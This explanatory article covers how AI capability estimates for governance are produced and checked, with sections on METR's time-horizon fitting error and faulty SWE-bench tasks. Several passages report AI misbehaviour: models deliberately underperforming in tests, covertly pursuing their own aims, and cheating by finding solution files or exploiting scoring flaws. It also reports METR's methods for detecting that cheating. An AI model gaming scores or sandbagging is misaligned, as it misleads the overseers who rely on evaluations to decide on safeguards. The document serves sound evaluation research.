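# How AI capability estimates used in governance are made, checked and cited

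## What a capability estimate is and how it reaches a rule

A capability estimate is a number or graded judgement about what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, together with the conditions of the measurement. For example, "solves 62% of these programming problems in one attempt, with a code editor and an hour for each" is a capability estimate, but "good at programming" is not, because it gives a second tester nothing to check. Laws, company safety policies and official reports use these estimates to separate models that can be sold as they are from models that first need more testing or tighter security.

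Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI also run tests. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, test some models before release by arrangement with the developer. University researchers write many of the benchmarks that these groups run. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that as of December 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user and depended on developers' goodwill for anything more.

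Both laws and company policies use capability estimates. The European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk" (Article 51 and Annex XIII) and to show that high-risk systems are accurate, robust and secure (Article 15), according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's research centre. Regulators apply such provisions, and standards bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on how to test. Companies set thresholds in their policies, which are levels of capability at which they promise to do something. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have all tied safeguards to test results in this way. Some thresholds instead use training compute,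 the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in for capability.

### From tasks to a decision

Suppose a developer has promised to tighten the security around any model that can exploit at least 70% of a certain class of software flaw, and an evaluator tests whether a new model reaches that threshold. The model, policy and figures are invented, but the errors in this example occur in real evaluations.

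The evaluator first has to turn "can attack software" into tasks that a computer can mark. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) breaks this into a phenomenon, a task that stands for it, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, the phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning", the task is school word problems and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The evaluator here collects 800 flaws from public archives because they are at hand, so all of them have already been found and written up, and they may be the easier ones. Choosing tasks this way is common. The 29 experts who reviewed 445 benchmark papers for the study found that 12.3% of the benchmarks took their tasks solely from whatever was readily available and another 27.0% did so in part, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are rough, since two experts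 coding the same paper agreed only moderately (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The next step is elicitation, the effort to get the model's best performance. The evaluator writes instructions, sets how long the model may reason, and builds a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it through the task. Weak elicitation produces a low score that reflects the evaluator's work more than the model's ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software exploitation, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one type. With a new scaffold from an effort called Project Naptime, the same model reached 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

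Evaluators can also err in the other direction, by tuning their prompts on the same tasks that produce the final score. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the testing bodies of nine countries and the European Union in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists this among the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests, as a rule of thumb, tuning on 70–80% of the tasks and keeping 20–30% unseen for the reported result. The imaginary evaluator tunes on 600 flaws and holds back 200.

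On those 200 tasks the model succeeds 124 times, or 62%. If ten of the tasks have faulty answer keys that reject correct solutions, and the model in fact solved all ten, its true score is 67%. If the training data contained twenty of the flaws with their solutions, and the model recited the answers, its score on the other 180 is 58%. Such contamination can have a large effect. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Narayanan and Kapoor in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from a programming contest site if they dated from before 5 September 2021, but none that appeared later. The International Network's guidance adds some less visible faults. A model may cheat, for instance by finding a solution file in the test environment, and a hosting company may serve a compressed version of the model that performs worse than the original. The score also depends on how successes are counted.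 A model that solves a task three times in ten scores 30% on average, 97% if one success in ten attempts is enough, and 22% if it needs at least two successes in three attempts.

The score then needs an uncertainty interval. Treating the 200 tasks as independent gives 62% plus or minus about 7 points, so the whole range, 55% to 69%, is below the 70% threshold. Suppose instead that the flaws come from twenty software projects, ten from each, and that a model that succeeds on one flaw in a project tends to succeed on the others. With a correlation of 0.3 within projects, the standard correction for clustered samples nearly doubles the margin, and the same results give a range of 49% to 75%, which includes the threshold. A time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model should complete at a stated success rate) depends even more on the choice of statistical model,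 because it comes from a fitted curve. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. An interval of this kind applies only to other flaws from the same archives, attacked with the same scaffold, so it does not cover uncertainty from the earlier steps.

How much of this others can discover depends on what the evaluator publishes. The International Network asks evaluators to keep full logs, record the model version, provider and settings, and number the versions of the test. But Eriksson and colleagues report that Reuel and colleagues found scripts for replicating the results in only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had to the model.

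Other people then cite the number. "62% (49 to 75), one attempt, July version, flaws from public archives" may become "below the threshold" in a policy paper, whose readers cannot recover the caveats. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) describes a precedent from economics. In 2010, Reinhart and Rogoff reported that a country's annual growth falls by about two percent once its external debt reaches 60% of GDP, and politicians used the finding to defend austerity. In 2014, Bell and colleagues reported missing data and errors in the calculations, and found no common trend across the rich countries of the OECD. How much the paper influenced policy is open to dispute (the EU's 60% debt limit dates from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992), but the check came years after the number had entered the debate.

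Estimates also go out of date because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks. When the imaginary developer reads "below the threshold" and leaves its security as it is, it may already be running a newer version that nobody has tested.

### What a failed test can show

That decision also requires inferring from "the model failed the test" that "the model cannot do the dangerous thing". Regulators can hardly avoid this inference, because they cannot let a model attempt a real attack to see whether it succeeds, and they could never clear a model based on a test if they accepted no evidence that a capability is absent.

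*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers currently judge whether a model is safe. They identify ways the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for those harms, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, they take some action, such as withholding release. If it can't, they treat the model as safe. That conclusion is justified only if the evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, failure at the proxy task rules out success at the dangerous one, and the elicitation was good enough.

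The two researchers think these assumptions may be defensible for misuse by people, where evaluators have to outdo the attackers and can have help that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. They see no way at present to justify the assumptions for a model acting on its own, since it might find routes that no human considered or underperform in tests on purpose. A developer that tests today's model to clear its successor must make further assumptions. It must assume that weaker "precursor" abilities will appear far enough before the dangerous ones for periodic tests to catch them. It must also assume that forecasters can track everything that feeds into capability and predict well from it, though they have no track record of doing so.

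Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review the justifications, and halt development if the justifications are inadequate. They consider so many of the assumptions unjustifiable today that the halt would apply to nearly any high-risk system. A regulator could adopt the disclosure requirement without the halt.

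Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. It used situational awareness and stealth as a proxy for that capability, because it held that such harm would require both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human, and its tests indicated that the model lacked at least one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges this argument with two accidents that involved no stealth: the CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and the faulty software with which the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012. Accidents are an imperfect match for deliberate sabotage, but these undercut the premise that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm.

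A clean test result still has some value, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much. Kaur works for the research arm of a security vendor, though the arithmetic is easy to check. Compare two hypotheses: the model produces harmful output at a rate p, or at half that rate. After n independent trials without a single harmful output, the odds in favour of the higher rate shrink by the factor

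((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

With 520 prompts, the odds fall to about 7% of their starting value if p is 1%, which is strong evidence, but only to 77% if p is 0.1%. Cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts when p is 1% and, by the same formula, about 460,000 when p is 0.001%.

All this concerns how often the model misbehaves under one particular procedure. Kaur concludes that a clean result carries almost no evidence about whether some other procedure could draw out the harmful output, however many prompts the tester uses. The calculation agrees with Barnett and Thiergart on this point. It also suggests putting effort into procedures that better distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failure carries as much evidence as about 4,400 clean ordinary prompts at p = 0.1%. Kaur chose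 those rates for illustration, and estimating them for a real test would be a research project.

### Who checks, and what they can see

| Check | What happens | What the checker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | Someone else recalculates the estimate from the same recorded results | Raw results, sometimes the code |
| Reproduction | Someone else runs the same test afresh | The tasks and the model |
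| Expert review | Specialists judge the method and the argument | Mostly the published text |
| Public comment | Anyone may respond in writing to a draft | The draft |
| Audit | An independent party checks a developer's claims, and the evidence for them, against stated criteria | The company's internal records, often its staff and the model too |

Reanalysis would reveal the clustering mistake in the imaginary cyber test, provided the results file names the project behind each flaw. It would miss the weak scaffold, because the file records only what the model did with the tools it had. A new run with better tools could reveal that problem, but it would still use the faulty answer keys if the second team kept the same tasks. Terms for these checks vary. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams use "replicability" when a new team keeps the original set-up and "reproducibility" when it changes the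 method or the data.

Expert reviewers depend on what the developer chose to publish. The six people who reviewed the DeepMind argument each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with the company. They could not tell whether the argument had influenced the decision to release the model, or whether "internal deployment" meant only DeepMind or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. Public comment brings in people nobody would have thought to invite, but they also work from the text, and the body that wrote the draft decides which comments to act on.

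An audit of a leading AI developer, as Brundage and colleagues define it, combines verification, which confirms a specific claim such as a training-compute figure, with evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. The auditor draws on non-public material such as training records, governance documents and staff interviews. Without that access, an outsider would struggle to learn that a developer ran a test five times and published the mildest result. Brundage and colleagues judged at the start of 2026 that full auditing of this kind did not yet exist, though they counted a few reviews as early examples at the lowest level of assurance. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a more modest role for outsiders, who may confirm or supplement a developer's own assessment "where appropriate".

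The cases range from programming tests to biological weapons, and the same questions apply to each: who made the number, who used it, what was wrong with it, who noticed, and whether anyone corrected it, both at the source and in the documents that had already cited it.

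## METR's time horizon and its fitting error

METR publishes time horizons for AI models, measured on software tasks. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model is usually several times faster than the person on the tasks it completes.

METR plots the time horizon of each leading model against its release date. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law, and that the chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders, among others. Official documents such as the International AI Safety Report cite the time horizon, and the UK AI Security Institute uses the same idea in its cyber tests. The calculation behind the chart contained a mistake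 until 3 March 2026, and correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### How METR turns test runs into hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. Since January 2026 METR has used a larger set called Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, each scored by a program. Of these, 157 come from HCAST, a collection of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Another 66 are single steps that take a person seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. The last five are machine-learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. Tasks between these extremes include looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia, which takes a person one minute, and fixing the input files of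 a molecular simulation, which takes nine minutes.

METR measures how long a task takes people by timing paid contractors with about five years' relevant experience, then taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An arithmetic mean would give times about 25% longer, according to Thomas Kwa of METR. METR leaves out failed attempts, partly because its pay scheme encouraged contractors to guess, or to give up early and move on to tasks that would earn them money more easily. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, because contractors failed more than half of their attempts at many of them. Where METR has no usable human time, a researcher estimates one, sometimes with an expert's help. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of tasks have estimated times, but the share is far higher among the tasks that matter most for today's models.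 METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

The contractors are also new to the code they work on. When METR gave some of them real problems from one of its own repositories, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain it. A "two-hour task" therefore takes a capable newcomer two hours, but an experienced employee might need only minutes.

Each model then tries each task several times, six according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tracker page where it publishes results, and typically eight according to the note that it published after the correction. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to these results that links a task's human time t to the model's chance of success p:

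p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The curve has two unknowns, which METR estimates separately for every model. The first, h, is the 50% time horizon, because p is exactly one half when t equals h. The second, β, is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR looks for the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, by maximising

Σ w × [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

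where S is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded and w is the task's weight. The weights are there because some tasks closely resemble each other. HCAST has a family of crossword tasks, for instance, which ask for grids of different sizes. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a lone task instead of 16 times.

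The same two numbers, h and β, give the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, it is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR therefore does not measure the 80% horizon separately, and a model that improves only on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, as Kwa points out.

METR calculates the uncertainty interval with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random from its task set, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and fits the curve again. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The interval does not account for errors in the human times or a badly chosen curve.

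### A worked example

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a corrected 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes, in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Its slope follows from its 80% horizon. METR reports that an adjustment for noise raises the 80% horizon by 9%, to 76 minutes, so the unadjusted value must be about 70. Then

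β = ln 4 / ln(719/70) ≈ 0.595

and for a task that takes a person eight hours, or 480 minutes,

p = 1 / (1 + (480/719)^0.595) ≈ 0.56

The fitted curve predicts that Opus 4.6 will complete 81% of one-hour tasks, 56% of eight-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it has no data from the range where this model would nearly always fail. The curve for the longest tasks depends largely on the formula, and small changes to the fit can greatly change the task length at which it predicts 50% success.

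An average of this kind can also hide differences between tasks, because the time a task takes humans only roughly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR reports that on tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The penalty on the slope

Statisticians often add a penalty for large coefficients to a fit, a practice called regularisation, so that a small or noisy dataset does not produce extreme values. METR's code did this to the slope. Instead of maximising the sum above, it maximised

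10 × (the sum above) − β²

Because the fit penalized steep slopes, it gave a smaller β than the data alone would have, making every curve slightly too flat.

Whether a flatter curve raises or lowers the horizon depends on the model. Suppose the data settle the success rate firmly at one task length, t₀, whatever the slope, and call that rate p₀. Rearranging METR's formula gives

ln(50% horizon) = ln t₀ + ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) / β

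ln(80% horizon) = ln t₀ + [ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) − ln 4] / β

For a strong model, p₀ is above one half, so the last term in the first line is positive, and a smaller β makes it larger, which raises the 50% horizon. For a weak model, the term is negative, so a smaller β lowers the 50% horizon. If p₀ is near one half, the 50% horizon changes little. In the second line, the bracket is negative whenever p₀ is below 80%, so a smaller β lowers the 80% horizon. This simplifies what a real fit does, but it matches the pattern METR describes, in which 50% horizons are too high for strong models and too low for weak ones, and 80% horizons are generally too low for all models.

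In late February, for example, METR listed Opus 4.6 with a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.53. Removing the penalty raised the slope to about 0.6 and cut the 50% horizon by 17%. The curves with and without the penalty cross at a task length of between two and three hours, where both give a success rate of about 71%.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success with the penalty | Predicted success without it |
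|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 81% |
| 8 hours | 58% | 56% |
| 30 hours | 41% | 37% |

Fixing the error lowered METR's headline figure by two and a half hours, but the error had changed the predicted success on an eight-hour task by only two percentage points. It was also small compared with the uncertainty METR had already published. The news site Aigazine, in *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New AI Task Time Horizon Record*, gave the original interval as six to nearly 98 hours. Aigazine interpreted that range as showing how much AI work varies with task complexity, but the range mostly shows how much the result depends on which tasks METR happens to have.

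It isn't clear how long the penalty was in place, because METR writes only that the fit included it until 3 March 2026. Kwa and colleagues varied a regularisation parameter between 0.01 and 0.2, so they already knew in 2025 that the fit contained a penalty. If their parameter is the reciprocal of the factor of 10 in the formula, as in some common software, the setting that METR later called a mistake corresponds to 0.1, which is within the range they tested. They concluded that the trend was not sensitive to this parameter. That was a reasonable finding at the time, because the best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and METR had many longer tasks to constrain the curve. By early 2026 the best models had horizons close to the length of the longest tasks, and the same setting affected the results.

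It is also unclear who found the mistake. The tracker's log has one line about it, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists "a modelling error correction", and METR's longer note of 20 March explains the mathematics, but none of them includes the finder's name. On the forum LessWrong, the commenter tdko wrote that METR had "discovered an issue" and that the estimate for Opus 4.6 had dropped from 14.5 hours to 12. This suggests that someone inside METR noticed the mistake, though tdko gave no source. Two outside reanalyses posted on LessWrong before the correction both described METR's method as an ordinary logistic fit and did not mention the penalty, even though METR's analysis code was public.

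METR corrected its tracker promptly and explained the error in more detail than most evaluators would, but older figures are still in circulation. The widely quoted finding that time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024 dates from January, so it relies on the penalised fit. The tracker page still lists GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes. That value comes from the old task set, and METR had raised it to 3 hours 34 minutes in January.

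### How far other choices move the result

After finding one mistake, METR looked for other choices in its analysis that could affect the results as much. It focused on Opus 4.6, the model closest to the end of the task set.

| Calculation for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As first published, with the penalty | 14 h 30 min |
| Penalty removed | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
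| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. Removing the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop comes from removing the RE-Bench tasks. On four of them, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%, 25% to 100%, 25% to 86% and 50% to 100% between the older Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

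Contamination is an obvious possible explanation for the scores. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other problems that involve making something run faster or score higher, as the RE-Bench tasks do. METR concludes that the scores are probably genuine and that a handful of tasks can move the result this much. That explanation seems more likely, but the main evidence against contamination is a statement from Anthropic, whose model benefits from the scores.

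The shape of the curve also affects the estimates. METR's formula predicts a success rate very close to 100% on the easiest tasks, but models occasionally fail even those. If the curve predicts 99.9% and the model manages 90%, the mismatch makes the fit much worse, and the fitting process compensates by flattening the whole curve, as the penalty did. METR tested this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. A tally that critics posted on LessWrong in April 2026 is consistent with this flattening. Opus 4.6 had passed 94% of attempts at tasks of roughly 16 to 66 minutes, where METR's corrected curve predicts between 81% and 91%.

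METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the data, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR then compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting its results from the other families. The logistic curve with a single slope for all models predicted best. The old penalty had pulled every slope towards zero without good reason. Pulling the slopes towards their average improved the predictions, and stronger pulling improved them further, until all the slopes were the same.

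Errors in the human times are harder to deal with. METR compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and found that 80% of single attempts were within about a factor of three of the true length, compared with a factor of four for researchers' estimates. With this much noise, METR will tend to have overestimated the length of many of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of models that can do them.

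METR tried two remedies. Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task cut recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. METR also added noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, but METR warns that the true correction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. Leaving out failed human attempts biases the horizon in the opposite direction, because it makes long tasks look too short, and METR did not estimate that effect here.

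Only five of the 31 longest tasks have measured times, so nobody can say which error is larger. Kwa notes a colleague's concern that a systematic error in the estimated task lengths could make progress in 2025 appear to have accelerated more or less than it did.

METR emphasises that the alternatives generally stay inside its published intervals. It considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any part of the analysis, and the January revision supports this. After METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR attributes the shift to new tasks of slightly different difficulty, which it selected without a rigid rule.

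Still, the intervals are so wide that staying inside them proves little, and most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizon. If a single figure is needed for Opus 4.6, one between seven and ten hours is better than the official twelve.

### What outsiders found

In the first of the two forum reanalyses, from December 2025, a critic argued that people were drawing huge conclusions from very few tasks. During 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and the original set had only 14 tasks that long. Many were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, and METR's documentation described their subjects, so a developer could have trained on similar problems, on purpose or by accident. The critic pointed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed about 60% of tasks between one and two hours but none of the six between two and four. METR's curve averaged over this odd pattern and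 gave a horizon of 59 minutes.

The critic also suspected that the logistic formula almost guaranteed an exponential trend. One of METR's researchers, speaking for himself, replied that many other curves give the same trend. This part of the criticism also fails for a simpler reason. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the fit doesn't use release dates, so the steady growth over time has to come from the data. Another reader tested whether the trivial tasks lasting only seconds were responsible for the link between human time and AI success. Without those tasks, the slope barely changed (from −0.072 to −0.076), but the fit was much looser (R² fell from 0.83 to 0.51).

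The objection about the small number of tasks is much stronger, and METR largely accepts it. Kwa wrote in January 2026 that the dataset's size had been fine at first but was becoming a problem. METR had by then published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, but he wrote that he had "really no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He instead defends the long-run doubling time, because an error in task difficulty tends to shift all models' horizons together.

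The second reanalysis, from February 2026, used a Bayesian version of item response theory, the statistics behind standardised school tests. This method gives each task its own difficulty, which depends only partly on how long the task takes humans. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for the models as an average task 4.7 times as long. The analyst then fitted four paths of progress over time, including one that levels off and two that accelerate. All four fitted the data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

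Kwa and colleagues had preferred a steady exponential. One of METR's authors objected that the new analysis began with models from 2023 and left out results going back to GPT-2 in 2019. The analyst added the older models and reached much the same conclusion, though the data then had a visible bend that no single smooth curve fitted well. On the evidence so far, the data describe past growth much better than they predict future growth.

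The two sides also disagreed about 80% horizons. An 80% horizon can mean the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of average difficulty, or on randomly chosen tasks. The second is much shorter, because some tasks are far harder than their length suggests. The analyst claimed that METR was estimating the first. For Opus 4.5, his model gave about 110 minutes for an average task and 5 minutes for a random one, while METR had published 42 minutes.

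The METR author replied that METR's method was closer to the second question, since its fit includes every task of a given length, easy or hard. The analyst then withdrew his description. A statistician who works with METR agreed that the random-task version was the right one to report. But for recent leading models, his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while the forum analysis gave horizons that were a small fraction of METR's. He suggested that the forum analysis treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. He was also surprised that critics said so little about those estimates, which he considered one of the measure's most straightforward weaknesses.

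Nguyen and Fithian, both statisticians at UC Berkeley, published the most thorough outside check in October 2026. They used METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and tested each method on task families left out of the fitting. A single shared slope was more accurate than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures, which confirms METR's own finding from March. They then dropped the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, which improved the predictions again.

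The more flexible curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both steps look the same on METR's chart. Most of the affected models date from the GPT-4 era, and some of their new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest recent models, the methods give nearly the same horizons.

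Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore rank and space the models well by general ability at these tasks, even where its values should not be read as minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

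All of these checks reanalyzed METR's own record of passes and failures, so they could not have revealed a faulty scoring program. A wrong estimate of human time could show up only as a task that seemed unusually easy or hard. Outsiders can run only some of the tasks themselves, because METR keeps most of them private to prevent contamination.

METR tested models in Claude Code and Codex, the developers' own coding tools, and found no significant difference from its usual scaffolds. The critics who posted in April 2026 had complained that METR never ran these tests and so underestimated what the models could do, but they later corrected their post. A METR researcher conceded another of their points, that the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was beyond what the current tasks could measure accurately.

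### Past the longest tasks

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's June estimates of the time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed how unreliable they can be. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

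METR's standard procedure is to search for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring, with keyword filters, language models and manual checks. Several people review each flagged run before METR settles its score. When a model fails few tasks, decisions about a small number of runs can determine its estimated time horizon, because there are few failures to constrain the fitted curve. The highest of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 24 times the lowest, whereas the fitting error changed results by at most a fifth. Two of the three estimates are also well beyond the length of METR's longest task, so they are extrapolations along an assumed curve.

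In August, the last entry in the tracker's log was still from 8 May, and the page did not include GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, Nguyen and Fithian also described the chart as ending with Claude Mythos in May.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to build and time. METR and Epoch AI worked together on one set, MirrorCode, in which models have to rebuild existing software. According to a METR researcher, its tasks turned out less representative than the current ones, and models solved part of the set while it was still in development. Another METR researcher expects the cost of new tasks to grow exponentially with their length while their relevance declines, since people rarely do more than 16 hours of work in isolation. He thinks METR could plausibly tell next year whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether a model's time horizon is above 200 hours.

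## Faulty tasks in SWE-bench and FrontierMath

Finding a wrong answer key requires examining the task itself. Recalculating an estimate from recorded results, as outsiders did with METR's time horizons, can't reveal one. People who examined tasks in SWE-bench, a family of programming benchmarks, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, found faults in between 16% and 42% of them.

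Developers use such scores in safety decisions as well as in advertising. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* linked the benchmark to the company's Preparedness Framework and argued that OpenAI had to examine its tests carefully to avoid underestimating or overestimating a model in an important area of risk.

### How SWE-bench marks a code change

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a real "issue", a report of a bug or missing feature on the code-hosting site GitHub. A human programmer has already resolved the issue by changing the code. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before that change, and has to write its own change.

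A program then applies the model's change and runs two sets of tests, which the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass on code that resolves the issue. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass if the change has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

The tests come from the human programmer's change and may reject other ways of solving the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make pylint show type hints in its diagrams, as requested in an issue. The human solution included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name, although the name doesn't appear in the issue. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function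 fails because the tests crash before checking its code. In another task, from the mathematics library sympy, the human programmer fixed three issues at once. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

OpenAI tried to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench in 2024. Three expert engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. This smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard benchmark in announcements of new models.

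### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It had at least six experienced engineers independently review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team rechecked any fault they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

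| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of the solution that the issue does not mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for functions that the issue does not ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

OpenAI's summary says all 82 tasks have tests that reject correct solutions, but its detailed account attributes the faults to the tests, the task descriptions or both. If the tests for the seven tasks in the "other" group accept correct solutions, then 75 tasks have tests that reject them.

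OpenAI also suspected that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One came from the web framework Django, and its tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced the parameter and expected hidden tests to check the new behaviour.

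To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each task and its solution, and 15 turns to test what the other model had memorized. Another model graded the answers, and a further check screened the worst cases for any in which GPT-5 had revealed too much. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task and its fix from the task's identifier alone.

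This is good evidence that all three models were trained on some of the tasks. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI published only a few examples and didn't say how many tasks were contaminated. OpenAI competes with the other two developers on this benchmark, but its audit also found evidence of contamination in its own model.

### What 82 faulty tasks do to a score

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. A model that always writes correct code but can't guess the hidden tests' extra requirements would fail all 82 and score 83.6%. The best score in February, 80.9%, was close to that limit, but the roughly 404 tasks solved could include any number of the faulty ones, from none to all.

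| Faulty tasks passed by a model that scores 80.9% | Its success rate on the other 418 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 31, if GPT-5.2's "almost impossible" tasks are all among the 82 | 89% |
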